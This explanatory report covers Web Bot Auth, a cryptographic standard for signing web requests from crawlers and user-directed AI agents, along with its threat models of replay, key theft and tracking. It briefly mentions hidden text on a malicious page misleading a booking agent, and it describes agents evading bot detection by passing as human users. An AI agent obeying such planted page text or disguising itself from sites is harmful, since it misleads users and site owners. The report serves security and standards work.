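# Signed web requests from user-directed AI agents and from crawlers: whom a signature should identify and how sites should respond

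## Who sends automated requests, and why do sites want to tell them apart?

Websites receive requests from people using browsers and from programs called bots. Search engines send bots to index pages, AI companies send them to collect training text, and AI assistants now visit sites to carry out tasks for individual users. Some of the companies behind these programs attach a cryptographic signature to each request so a site can check where the request came from. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is standardizing the main method, Web Bot Auth. Both bots that gather pages for a company and agents that act for one person can use it.

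### What a site learns from a request

To load a page, the visitor's program, called the client, sends a request to the site's server, which returns the page or refuses. The request comes from an IP address, the number that tells the network where to deliver the reply. Most clients also send a User-Agent header, a short text that gives the client's name and version. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, sends a header that includes its name and a link to a page about it. An ordinary copy of Chrome sends one that mentions Chrome.

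None of this proves who sent the request. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, explained in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that web clients are unauthenticated by default and give the server only partial signals. The server also cannot detect what happens to the page afterwards. One person may read it, or a program may archive it and feed it into a larger system.

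### Crawlers, chat fetchers and browser agents

A crawler collects many pages on its operator's schedule and for its operator's purposes. Examples include Googlebot, which reads pages for Google's search index, and GPTBot. In *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025, Lee described GPTBot's work as a single repetitive task that serves the company operating it.

A chat fetcher retrieves a web page when a chatbot needs it to answer a user's question. If someone asks the chatbot Claude how many bags an airline allows, Anthropic's Claude-User program may fetch the airline's baggage page. The program reads the page but doesn't click buttons or fill in forms.

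A remote browser is a full browser that runs on a company's servers, where an AI agent clicks, scrolls and types for a user. OpenAI offers one in ChatGPT Work, and Meta's personal agent, Muse, has one in its own cloud virtual machine.

A local browser agent does similar work on the user's own device. Claude in Chrome, for example, works in the page the user already has open and in the accounts where the user is signed in, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. Anthropic's desktop app also has a built-in browser that starts without the user's logins, though the user can bring them over site by site.

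A user-directed agent is an AI system that uses either sort of browser to carry out a task a person has just given it. Chat fetchers are harder to classify. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of browsing agents, counts them as crawlers. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026), the post that set out Cloudflare's new categories, puts them in an "Agent" class with browser agents, because both act for a person who is often waiting for the result. A site owner who blocks that class therefore blocks both the chat fetcher that reads the baggage page and the browser agent that would buy the ticket.

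### A flight booking and a crawl

Suppose that a traveller tells a hosted assistant to book the cheapest return flight to New York next month, much as in one of Lee's examples. The assistant opens a remote browser, goes to an airline's site, enters the cities and dates, compares fares, picks a flight and fills in the traveller's details. That same afternoon, a search company's crawler requests the site's pages on routes, fares and baggage rules, which no traveller asked it to fetch, so that the company can answer searches about them later.

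Agents can already handle this kind of booking. Wang and colleagues built a mock travel site with date pickers, drop-down menus and a multi-step form, and all seven agents they tested completed the task. Most took about three minutes or less, and the slowest took up to ten. Commercial products may stop earlier on a real site. OpenAI states in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, that at launch its remote browser cannot sign in to websites or complete payments, so a traveller using it would have to finish the purchase.

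The booking involves the end user who gave the instruction, the operator that runs the assistant, the developer of the AI model, the host of the browser and the airline, whose site receives the requests. One company can be operator, developer and host, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, or separate firms can fill these roles. For example, a travel start-up could build its assistant on Anthropic's model Claude and rent browsers from Browserbase, which hosts them for AI applications and publishes instructions for connecting Claude agents to them.

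| Party | Booking through ChatGPT | Booking through the start-up | Search crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The traveller | The traveller | None |
| Operator | OpenAI | The start-up | The search company |
| Model developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | None |
| Browser host | OpenAI | Browserbase | None |
| Site | The airline | The airline | The airline |

Trusting one of these firms does not mean trusting the others. Lee and Becker give the example of the payments company Stripe, which a site owner may trust without trusting everyone who uses its tools in a weekend project.

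### How much traffic is automated

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic range from under a third to well over half, mainly because they count different things. The highest recent figure comes from Cloudflare, whose chief executive posted data in June 2026 showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Affiverse notes that these data cover only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. Bots made 35.5% of requests of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which used Cloudflare's public data. The gap probably arises because a person's browser loads many images and scripts with each page, while many bots request only the HTML.

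People made only 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, according to PPC Land's report on Cloudflare's review of that year, so bots were already ahead on average. That makes it hard to accept Prince's claim that bots overtook people in June, which was earlier than he had expected.

Other companies see other parts of the web. The security firm Imperva reported in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) that bots made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. TechnologyChecker attributes the high figure to Imperva's work defending login pages, checkouts and similar targets, where automated abuse concentrates. Fastly, which like Cloudflare delivers and protects sites' content, counted 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). An analyst whom Osmonbekov (2026) interviewed for *Turns out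 Dead Internet Theory was right* said the figures disagree because no provider sees the whole web, so there is no standard measure.

The best current figure for bots' share of all web requests is 35.5%. However, the bot share Cloudflare reports jumped by about two percentage points in a day in late September, at the same time in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, and treats the quarter's figure as provisional.

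User-directed agents account for very little of this so far. The bot-detection company DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI bots in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers made half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Browser agents made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August, but this was only about 0.7% of an average month's total. Muse made a third of the September requests, although Meta made it fully available only on September 22. These counts are probably too low. Osmonbekov points out that detection systems find bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, and an agent that behaves like a person in an ordinary browser can pass as human traffic.

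The mix of AI requests to a single site can be quite different from the mix across a large network. According to TechnologyChecker, requests prompted by a user's action made up only 3.66% of AI crawling across Cloudflare's network in the third quarter. But in the server logs behind Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026), OpenAI's chat fetcher, which visits pages to answer users' questions, made about 11,100 requests a day, while GPTBot, which collects training data, made only 790.

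### Why the difference matters to a site

The airline has several reasons to find out what is visiting its site, and some require much less information than others. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft for the IETF group that works on Web Bot Auth, sorts such reasons. If a crawler sends requests so fast that the site slows down for customers, the airline can limit it based on its behaviour alone. To keep bots out of its visitor statistics, the airline needs to know only whether a visitor is automated. To allow some companies' bots and refuse others, it needs to know which company runs each bot.

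The same is usually true of showing bots a different page. Nottingham mentions prices as information that some sites prefer to keep from bots. The airline may well want to hide its fares from a crawler that copies them for a competitor. But the traveller's agent cannot choose a ticket without seeing the fare, so an airline that hides fares from every automated visitor will lose that sale.

Publishers also want to know the purpose of a visit. According to the IETF's (2025) minutes of a July 2025 meeting, Chris Needham of the BBC reported that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com, even though the BBC used robots.txt, the file in which a site states which bots may visit which pages. The BBC wanted to know whether a bot was collecting training data or answering a user's query, because it might license those uses on different terms.

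Better identification also has opponents. Nottingham records a worry that once sites can authenticate bots, they may require all bots to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to launch and favour large companies. Some participants also object that finer control over bots gives sites power over how people read, including people who rely on accessibility tools or agents. Others think the volume of AI traffic justifies giving sites more control, and Nottingham adds that some bots are powerful enough to dominate the sites they visit.

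### Older ways to identify a bot

The User-Agent text is the easiest clue to read and also the easiest to fake, since any client can send any text. At the IETF meeting, Casey Gowrie of Vercel, a web hosting company, described bots that pose as Googlebot to get past sites' defences. Impostors also harm the bots they imitate, because a site that sees abuse under a crawler's name may block that name, shutting out the genuine crawler. The text often doesn't help sites identify browser agents, because many run on the same software as Chrome and send the same generic text.

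A site can check the name against the sender's IP address. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon publish lists of the addresses their bots use, but Search Engine Journal could not verify such a list for Meta's crawlers. Published lists also need constant upkeep because addresses change.

Cloud computing causes a deeper problem because many companies rent servers from the same few providers, and an address can pass from one customer to another or serve several at once. Suppose a fare scraper and the start-up's browser host rent from the same provider. If the airline blocks an address that the scraper used last week, it may turn away the traveller's assistant this week, and the assistant's operator will not learn why. If the airline instead allows the provider's whole range, the scraper gets in too. Nottingham notes that an operator also loses the reputation it had built up when it moves to new addresses.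 The problem affects agents in particular. In a sample of Muse's traffic, DataDome traced 99.3% of requests to cloud and content-delivery networks.

Sites can also check a visitor with reverse DNS, which uses the internet's directory of names. As PlainSignal (2025) describes it, the site looks up the hostname registered for the visitor's address, then checks that the hostname leads back to the same address. If it does, and the hostname belongs to a domain the site trusts, the site accepts the visitor. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can register a misleading name for it. The method works for a company with its own network, such as Google. But a rented server usually has a name in the cloud provider's domain, so the airline can't tell which customer was using it.

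All of these checks fail for a local browser agent, because its requests come from the user's home connection and carry an ordinary browser's User-Agent text, just as the user's own requests do.

Sites can still study how a visitor behaves. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse movement, using 1,000 trials of each of seven agents and sessions from 56 students. It detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's detection caught one. Some agents pasted text where a person would type, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers caution that future agents may behave more like people. Even a perfect classifier would reveal only which software was visiting, and the site would still have to guess which company ran it and for whom.

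A signature ties a request to a cryptographic key, so it stays valid when the operator changes cloud provider, and an impostor cannot produce it by copying a name. Whose name should go with the key is a separate question. The search company is the obvious choice for the crawl, but the signature on the booking could name the start-up, Anthropic, Browserbase, the traveller or some combination of them. The airline then has to decide whether to hold the agent to its rules for crawlers or treat it as the traveller's own browser, and to work out how far the law lets it choose.

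## How does a signed request work, and what does a valid signature prove?

Web Bot Auth uses public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It runs the private key and a piece of text through an algorithm to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes one character of the text, or signs it with a different private key, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a site can check signatures without being able to forge them.

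A password would be weaker than a signature because every site that held a bot's password could pose as the bot. The operator would also have to arrange a password with each site in advance. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF draft that defines Web Bot Auth, forbids signatures based on shared secrets.

*RFC 9421*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines the signature format. It is an existing standard for signing web requests, designed for many uses besides bots. A request often passes through other companies' servers on its way to a site, and those servers may reorder its headers or convert it to another version of HTTP. These harmless changes would break a signature over the request's exact bytes. The signer therefore chooses the parts of the request that matter, called the covered components. The signer and the site each assemble those parts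 into the same short text, called the signature base, and the signature applies to that text.

HTTPS encryption can't replace the signature, because it protects only one connection at a time. If Cloudflare stands in front of the airline's site, the agent connects to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare connects separately to the airline. A signature is part of the request, so it stays with it across both connections. Backman and colleagues let each application decide which parts of the request to sign, how to find the key and which algorithms to accept, and Web Bot Auth makes those choices for bots.

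### One request from start to finish

Suppose that the travel start-up publishes its keys at assistant.example and signs the requests its assistant makes. The assistant's browser asks the airline for a page of fares. With the long values shortened, the request looks like this:

```
GET /fares/new-york HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796119200;expires=1796119500;keyid="poqk...r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
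Signature: sig1=:Zx3f...Qw==:
```

The first two lines would appear in any request for the page. Web Bot Auth adds the other three.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The web address that leads to the start-up's public keys |
| `sig1` | A label that links the three headers |
| `"@authority"` | The signature covers the name of the site, airline.example |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | The signature covers the start-up's address |
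| `created` | When the start-up signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| `expires` | When the signature lapses (here five minutes later) |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint calculated from the public key |
| `tag` | A fixed text that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

All of these are mandatory, except that an agent may sign the full address of the page in place of the site's name. The text that the start-up signs is:

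```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796119200;expires=1796119500;keyid="poqk...r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The last line repeats the signature's own settings, so nobody can push back the expiry time without breaking the signature.

When the request arrives, the airline's server checks it as follows:

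1. It reads the Signature-Agent address and looks for keys it has already fetched from there.
2. If it has none, it fetches the start-up's key directory over HTTPS. The directory is a file that lists public keys, at a path that is the same on every host: `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
4. It checks that the tag is right and the signature has not expired.
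5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

The server keeps a copy of the directory, so it doesn't have to fetch it again for later requests from the start-up. Fetching the directory is risky because a stranger chooses the address the airline's server visits. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the airline's private network, or of a file large enough to tie up the server. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse private addresses, set a time limit and cap the size of the reply.

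A site can leave the whole check to the company that delivers its pages. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes much the same sequence, but the key had to be one that Cloudflare already knew. If any step failed, Cloudflare fell back on its older methods of identifying bots.

### Why the address is the identifier

The airline needs a stable name to identify the start-up in its logs and rules. Web Bot Auth uses the address of the start-up's key directory. It doesn't use the public key because operators should replace their keys from time to time, and each new key would make the start-up look like a different sender. To change keys, the start-up adds the new one to its directory, lists both for a while, then removes the old one. The address stays the same, so the airline's rules keep working.

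Strictly, the identifier is the address the airline fetched, without any query string. Otherwise an agent could add `?1`, then `?2`, to one address and look like a new signer each time. Until the airline fetches the address and finds the right key there, the header is an unverified claim, and Meunier and Major forbid sites from basing any rule on it.

The standard directory path also ties the keys to a domain, because the IETF reserves such paths for whoever runs the domain. An agent may instead point to a key file elsewhere on a host, but this is weaker evidence of who runs the domain, since a web hosting company may let each customer control some pages under its own domain. The difference matters to an airline that wants to match the signer to a crawler's name in robots.txt, because matching requires a domain, but not to one that only wants to limit how fast one signer sends requests.

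A site must also store each key with the address it came from. Suppose a scraper publishes its own key at scraper.example and sends the airline one honestly signed request. The airline fetches the key and stores it under its fingerprint alone. The scraper then signs a second request with the same key, but writes assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header. The airline finds the stored key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature, and logs the visit under the start-up's name. The airline never fetches the start-up's directory, so the start-up cannot detect the fraud or stop it by changing keys.

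Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up keys by both address and fingerprint. In the example, the airline would have no matching key on file for assistant.example. It would fetch the start-up's directory, fail to find the key there either, and decline to attribute the request to the start-up.

The opposite trick is to copy someone else's public key. Jonathan Hoyland warned at a November 2025 meeting that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the IETF's (2025) minutes. Someone who copies the key still lacks the private key, so they cannot sign requests with it. They also cannot pass off the owner's requests as their own, because the signature covers the owner's address. Earlier versions of the protocol let signers omit the address, but Meunier and Major made it compulsory in August 2026.

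### What the airline can conclude

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that someone holding a private key that matches a public key at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request, which here are the airline's name, the start-up's address and the signature's settings. The signer supplies the creation time, and the airline has no independent evidence that it is accurate.

A valid signature does not prove who operates the agent, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A scraper's operator could choose a domain name very close to a well-known company's, and the scraper's signatures would be just as valid as the company's. To learn that assistant.example belongs to the start-up, the airline needs other evidence, such as the start-up's public documentation or confirmation from a firm that has vetted it.

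A valid signature does not prove good conduct, since a bot can sign every request and still overload the site. It also does not prove authorization, so an airline cannot tell from it whether a traveller asked for a booking or agreed to the price. An agent may add a signed header that states its purpose, but the signature proves only that the key's holder made the statement. A request can also carry several companies' signatures, which the site checks one by one.

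The signature may not cover what the agent is asking for. The one in the example leaves out the page's path. A signature covers the body of a request, such as the passenger details in a booking form, only if the agent adds and signs a digest, which is a short code calculated from the body. Meunier and Major decided against requiring a digest because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. Booking agents do send a body, so the airline may want to require a digest at checkout.

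A valid signature does let the airline tell that today's visitor holds the same identity as last week's. This helps operators who want sites to recognise them. It is much less useful against those who don't, because a scraper that the airline has blocked can set up a new address or stop signing. Meunier and Major accept this and say that the protocol is for honest clients. Signatures are therefore more useful for listing bots to allow than for listing bots to block.

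Some IETF participants doubt that identity is the right thing to check. In the November 2025 minutes, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who a bot is or only how it behaves, and called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour. Her objection is strongest for problems that a site can observe directly, such as a flood of requests. It is weaker when the harm comes later, for example when a competitor collects fares without disrupting the site and then undercuts them, because the site can't detect that purpose from the bot's behaviour.

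### Verified, invalid, unverified and unsigned

Meunier and Major tell sites to keep three results of the check apart. A request with no signature is a fourth case.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature, key and times all pass | The start-up's request arrives within its five minutes |
| Invalid | One of the checks fails | The signature has expired, or the signer made it for a different site |
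| Unverified | The site lacks the information to decide | The start-up's directory is offline and the airline has no copy |
| Unsigned | There is nothing to check | A person opens the page in an ordinary browser |

The unverified result is the easiest to mishandle. If the airline trusted such requests, an impostor could get in by naming a directory that does not exist, but if it treated them as forgeries, it would block an honest operator whenever the operator's server went down. Meunier and Major recommend treating the result as one clue among those the site already uses, at least while the method is new.

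They also distinguish between two kinds of failed lookup. If the directory loads but no longer lists the key, the site should drop its stored copy, because operators retire keys by removing them from the directory. If the directory fails to load, the site must keep its stored copy. Otherwise a single outage would cancel an operator's keys at every site that tried to refresh them.

A site cannot learn anything about the sender from a missing signature. The request may come from a person, a bot whose operator has not adopted signing, or a bot whose operator is hiding its identity. Google, for instance, was signing only part of its automated traffic in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard*. A site that blocked every unsigned request made under Google's name would have blocked some genuine Google traffic.

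A site can ask for a signature by refusing the request and listing what it wants signed. An agent that supports the method can then sign the request and resend it. Ordinary browsers can't do this, so a site that asked every visitor for a signature would block its human customers.

### Replay and stolen keys

In a replay, someone who does not hold the signing key reuses a captured signature. HTTPS stops outsiders from reading a request in transit, but the site, any company that handles its traffic and anyone who gets into their logs can see the three headers. The signature in the example covers the airline's name, so it fails at any other site, but at the airline's site it works for any page and any action until it expires. Someone who copied it could send thousands of requests in the start-up's name during those five minutes.

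The main protection against reuse of a copied signature is a short expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a loose limit for a booking agent because a copied signature could stay usable for a whole day. Cloudflare used five minutes in the sample code it published with its first proposal. If the lifetime is very short, a request can fail when the two computers' clocks disagree. The draft's test examples use signatures that last 100 years so that programmers can keep testing with them, but Meunier and Major warn against copying that setting.

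A copied request passes every step listed in Cloudflare's July 2025 post if it arrives before the signature expires. The post presents the expiry check as a guard against replay, but the check stops only copies that arrive after that.

An agent can limit the damage further by signing more of the request. If the signature covers the method and the path, a copy of it works only for the same action on the same page. If it covers the full address, a copy also works only with the same search terms, but the signature breaks if a server along the way reorders them. The draft recommends these additions for agents that want narrower signatures but does not require them.

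The site can also accept each signature only once. The agent includes a nonce, a random value that it never reuses, and the site rejects any value it has seen before. This is simple on one server but harder for a large site, whose many servers must share the list of used values immediately to stop an attacker from using the same signature on two of them. Web Bot Auth makes nonces optional.

A stolen private key is a worse problem, because the thief can sign new requests of any kind. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, which would let an operator tell sites at once that a key is no longer good. The start-up can only delete the key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a site that refreshed just before the deletion would accept the thief's signatures for another 24 hours. Meunier and Major say that only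 short signature lifetimes act faster, but those limit the use of copied signatures and don't stop a thief with the key from making new ones. An operator can shorten the wait by giving its directory a shorter storage time, but sites must then fetch it more often.

### From proposal to working-group draft

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed this method and an alternative, mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate while the encrypted connection is being set up. A site that asks everyone for a certificate shows an error to people whose browsers have none, so Cloudflare suggested a flag that bots could use to announce that they had one. It preferred signatures because they need no change to the encryption layer and RFC 9421 already had working software. That same month, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare presented two drafts on the mailing list of the IETF's HTTP group, one on key directories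 and one on the signatures (Meunier, 2025).

The IETF discussed the idea at a meeting in Madrid in July 2025. According to the minutes, 120 people said the IETF was the right place for the work, one said it was not and six had no opinion. But participants also asked the chairs to clarify how an agent could act for a user without identifying the user, and one of the chairs, David Schinazi, said the charter clearly needed work.

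The IETF approved a charter and formed the working group on 23 October 2025. AI agents that retrieve or interact with content for end users are in its scope, along with search and training crawlers, web archivers and tools such as link checkers. The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, rules out seven kinds of work:

- authentication for content not meant for people, such as programming interfaces and links between agents
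- authentication of the end user behind a client or agent
- authentication for protocols other than HTTP
- authentication without cryptography
- a vocabulary for what bots intend to do
- tracking particular bots or giving them reputations
- techniques for telling bots that do not take part from clients that are not bots

Under these exclusions, the airline can recognise the start-up's assistant, but the group will not give it a standard way to learn which traveller sent the assistant or whether the operator has a good record. The BBC wanted to know a bot's purpose, but the group will not define labels for that either. It is unclear whether local browser agents are also excluded. Schinazi said in Madrid that an agent on a laptop was outside the initial charter, but the approved list of exclusions does not mention one.

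The agreement on the charter did not last. At the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants asked what problem the drafts were meant to solve, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations to discuss that question. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer watchdog whose bot checks the prices that an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices. Gillmor also shared the worry that the method would favour large companies. Eric Rescorla wanted the group to protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic, without singling out particular bots. Schinazi conceded that the chairs had perhaps moved too soon.

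In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) later proposed an alternative that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signature protocol at a July meeting.

On 1 September 2026 the working group adopted the signature protocol, written by Meunier and Google's Sandor Major, as its own draft. The group will now work from this text, which is still at an early stage. The working group had planned to send two specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval in April 2026, one for authentication and one for conveying further information about a bot, and a guide to good practice in August. The authentication draft had still not gone to the steering group when it was adopted, at least four months after the April date.

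The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The format has already changed once in a way that affects sites. Early signers sent the Signature-Agent address as plain quoted text, without a label such as `sig1`. New signers must use the label, but some deployments still send the old form, so a site that wants to recognise those deployments has to accept both forms.

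## How does signing for a live user differ from signing for a crawler?

A crawler and a booking assistant can send the same three signature headers, and an airline's site checks them the same way. But the assistant acts for a person, may have access to that person's account, and usually shares its signing key with other people's agents. These differences affect how much of each request the agent should sign, where its operator can keep the key, and what a site can learn from the key.

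| Point of comparison | Search crawler | User-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The operator's schedule | A person's instruction |
| Pages at one site | Often thousands | Usually the few that the task needs |
| Activity | Reads pages | Reads pages, fills in forms, places orders |
| Login | Usually none | Sometimes the user's own account |
| What the operator keeps | Copies for an index or a training set | Mainly the result, such as a booking |
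| Who chose the action | The operator | The user set the task and the model chose the steps |
| Who shares one key | One company's crawler | Often all customers of an agent service or browser host |

These are typical cases, and some bots fit neither column. A link checker, for example, may crawl only one site. Nottingham adds that a bot may act for one end user, a group, an organisation, or several of these at once.

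Who chose the action matters most when something goes wrong. A crawler that requests pages it should have left alone is following rules its operator wrote. If the assistant books the wrong flight, the start-up's signature looks the same whether the traveller gave a vague instruction, the model misread a date, or hidden text on a malicious page misled the model.

### How much of each request to sign

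Suppose the search company signs a request for the airline's baggage page at 10:00. The signature covers the airline's name but not the page, and it expires at 11:00. At 10:05, someone copies the signature from a log. For the next 55 minutes, the thief can request any page from the airline in the crawler's name. If the pages are public, the thief gains little, because anyone can read them without a signature. But the thief also gets any extra access the airline gives the crawler, such as a higher request limit, and the airline may blame the search company for the traffic.

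Now suppose the thief copies a one-hour signature from the start-up's assistant. The assistant was only loading a page of fares, but its signature doesn't cover the method, the part of a request that distinguishes loading a page from submitting a form. The thief can attach the signature to a booking form with different passenger details, and the airline will attribute the booking to the start-up.

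To get into the traveller's account, the thief needs the session cookie as well as the signature. The cookie is a secret value that the airline's site gives the browser at login and the browser sends back with each later request. A log that records every header may contain both, and a thief who has both could change the traveller's flights or spend their points.

The thief might not even need the signature, because the airline accepts unsigned requests from ordinary browsers. The thief could send the cookie alone and pass as the traveller. The airline can prevent this by recording that the start-up's agent opened the session and then refusing unsigned requests in that session.

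How much of a request an agent should sign depends on what the request does.

| Request | What to sign, besides the site's name and the signer's address | What a copy allows until it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler reads a public page | Nothing more | Any request to that site in the crawler's name |
| Agent searches for fares | Method, path and search terms | The same search |
| Agent submits passenger details | Method, path and a digest of the body | The same submission again |
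| Agent pays | Method, path, a digest of the body and a nonce | Nothing, if the site has already accepted that nonce |

For search terms, an agent can sign each term separately, which Meunier and Major describe as more robust than signing the full address.

Even if the agent signs its forms this carefully, a thief can copy a signature from an ordinary page view and attach it to a form if that signature covers only the site's name. The airline therefore has to reject any form whose signature leaves out the method, the path or the body, and ask the agent to sign it again.

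Signing more adds overhead. When a client sends many requests over one connection, HTTP compression can transmit a repeated header once and refer back to it, but a signature that changes with each request must be sent in full each time. This matters more to a crawler that fetches thousands of pages than to an assistant that makes one booking. Meunier and Major don't accept this overhead as a reason to reuse one fixed signature for many requests, which they list among the practices to avoid. To compute a digest, an agent must also hold the whole request body in memory before sending it, which is trivial for a booking form but not for a large upload.

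Checking every signature also takes computing time. A busy site can instead check one signature and then issue a session credential, such as a cookie, for the client's later requests. Meunier and Major warn that this gives a thief more time to misuse a copied signature, unless the credential expires with the signature and permits no more than the signature covered. The airline, for example, should not accept a payment on the strength of a credential it issued for a page of fares.

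### Who holds the key

A crawler's operator can keep the private key on its own servers, where few people and programs can reach it. The operator's software also chooses every request that the key signs.

A remote browser host keeps its key on servers too, but its customers, who may number in the thousands, decide what the browsers do. A customer never sees the key but can get a valid signature on almost any request by having the browser send it. If one customer scrapes fares while another customer's assistant books a flight, the airline sees the same signer for both, and blocking that signer stops both. Anyone who stole the host's key could sign as the host at any site, and the damage to the host's reputation would affect every customer.

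Separate keys reduce this problem. Meunier and Major advise operators to give two agents separate keys and directories if they want sites to distinguish them. Cloudflare does something similar with its URL Scanner, which runs on its remote browser service. According to Lee, the scanner always uses its own signature, so a site can allow it without allowing everything else the service's customers do.

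Keys on users' devices are harder to protect. If the start-up ships the same private key in every copy of its app, a skilled user or malware on the device may be able to extract it, because the app must be able to use the key. Anyone who obtains it can sign as the start-up from anywhere. The start-up can remove the key from its directory, but then no legitimate copy of the app can produce a valid signature until it receives a new key. A key in an open-source agent's published code would be public from the start.

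The start-up could instead keep the key on its server and have the app fetch a signature for each web request. This adds a delay and gives the start-up a record of the sites its users visit. The server must also check that each request for a signature comes from a genuine copy of the app, not a scraper imitating one.

Goose, an open-source agent that the payments company Block designed to run locally, was among the first agents that Cloudflare recognised by signature in August 2025. Under Lee's definition of that group, the agent's infrastructure or remote browsing platform must sign the requests. This suggests that Goose's signatures come from a server rather than the user's laptop.

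### What a separate key for each user would reveal

If the start-up gave each user a key, one user's abuse would not count against the others, and a thief who extracted a key could impersonate only that user. But sites could also use the key to track the user. An airline, a pharmacy and a newspaper could compare their logs and find that the same key had signed requests to all three, even if the user never logged in. Unlike a cookie, which a browser returns only to the site that set it, the key would be the same at every site.

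Meunier and Major recommend avoiding long-lived key identifiers to limit tracking. But changing keys often would not help much if each user has their own key directory address, because sites identify a signer by that address and could link every new key to the same person.

Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual exposes personal information, and suggest that keys represent a role, a company or an automated service. An earlier version put this suggestion in the IETF's formal requirement wording, but they dropped that wording in August 2026, so it is now only advice. In one of their own examples, a remote browser sends a request with the address agent.alice.example, which would identify the request to every site as coming from Alice's agent.

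A shared key identifies the start-up to the airline but not the user who sent the agent, so the airline can't limit one abusive user unless that user logs in, the start-up helps, or the agent presents an anonymous credential that lets the airline limit each user without identifying them. Crawlers don't raise this problem because no individual user directs their visits.

### Agents in the user's own browser

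Local browser agents are the hardest case because they raise the problems of storing a key on a device and of tracking, and because their requests look much like the user's own, often carrying the same login cookies.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how close this resemblance is. They built test sites with nine different sets of bot defences and recorded 1,383 visits in January and February 2026 from six AI agents, six older automation tools and people using ordinary browsers. They compared the visitors' IP addresses, browser attributes and the encryption options each client offers when it connects. The local agents used the user's own IP address and often offered the same encryption options as Chrome operated by a person. Most cloud agents offered a combination of options that no other tool in the study used.

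The person and the agent may also take turns in one session. The traveller logs in, the agent compares fares, and the traveller types in the card number. If the airline refused unsigned requests in that session, it would lock out the traveller. To sign correctly, the browser would have to track which requests the agent caused and sign only those.

Standards work has not yet settled how to treat an agent that drives a user's browser. At the IETF meeting in Madrid in July 2025, Sandor Major asked Casey Gowrie of Vercel how the company would handle such an agent. Gowrie wasn't sure, but said that sites should probably verify agents in data centres and that browser-based agents resembled today's traffic. The chair said at the meeting that local agents were outside the initial charter. An earlier draft of the charter covered "non-browser clients", which would seem to exclude an agent that drives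 Chrome, but the approved version covers "automated clients", so the group could take up local agents under that wording.

Fayolle and colleagues suggest that future defences may rely more on trust signals from the device's hardware, such as Private Access Tokens. With such a token, a device's maker can help confirm to a site that a request comes from a genuine device, without revealing whose device it is. This would avoid both a shared key that users can extract and a name for each user that sites can track. But because the traveller and the agent use the same laptop, the token couldn't show the airline which of them was using it.

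For now, most of these agents appear to send nothing that identifies them. Wang and colleagues give four of the agents they tested on users' devices as examples that do not use Web Bot Auth: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. A site can treat requests from such an agent as the user's own, or try to detect the agent in other ways.

### Telling visitors apart without a signature

Several recent studies tested whether a site can recognise crawlers, agents and people from their traffic and behaviour. Most report an F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed visitors or false alarms and lower otherwise.

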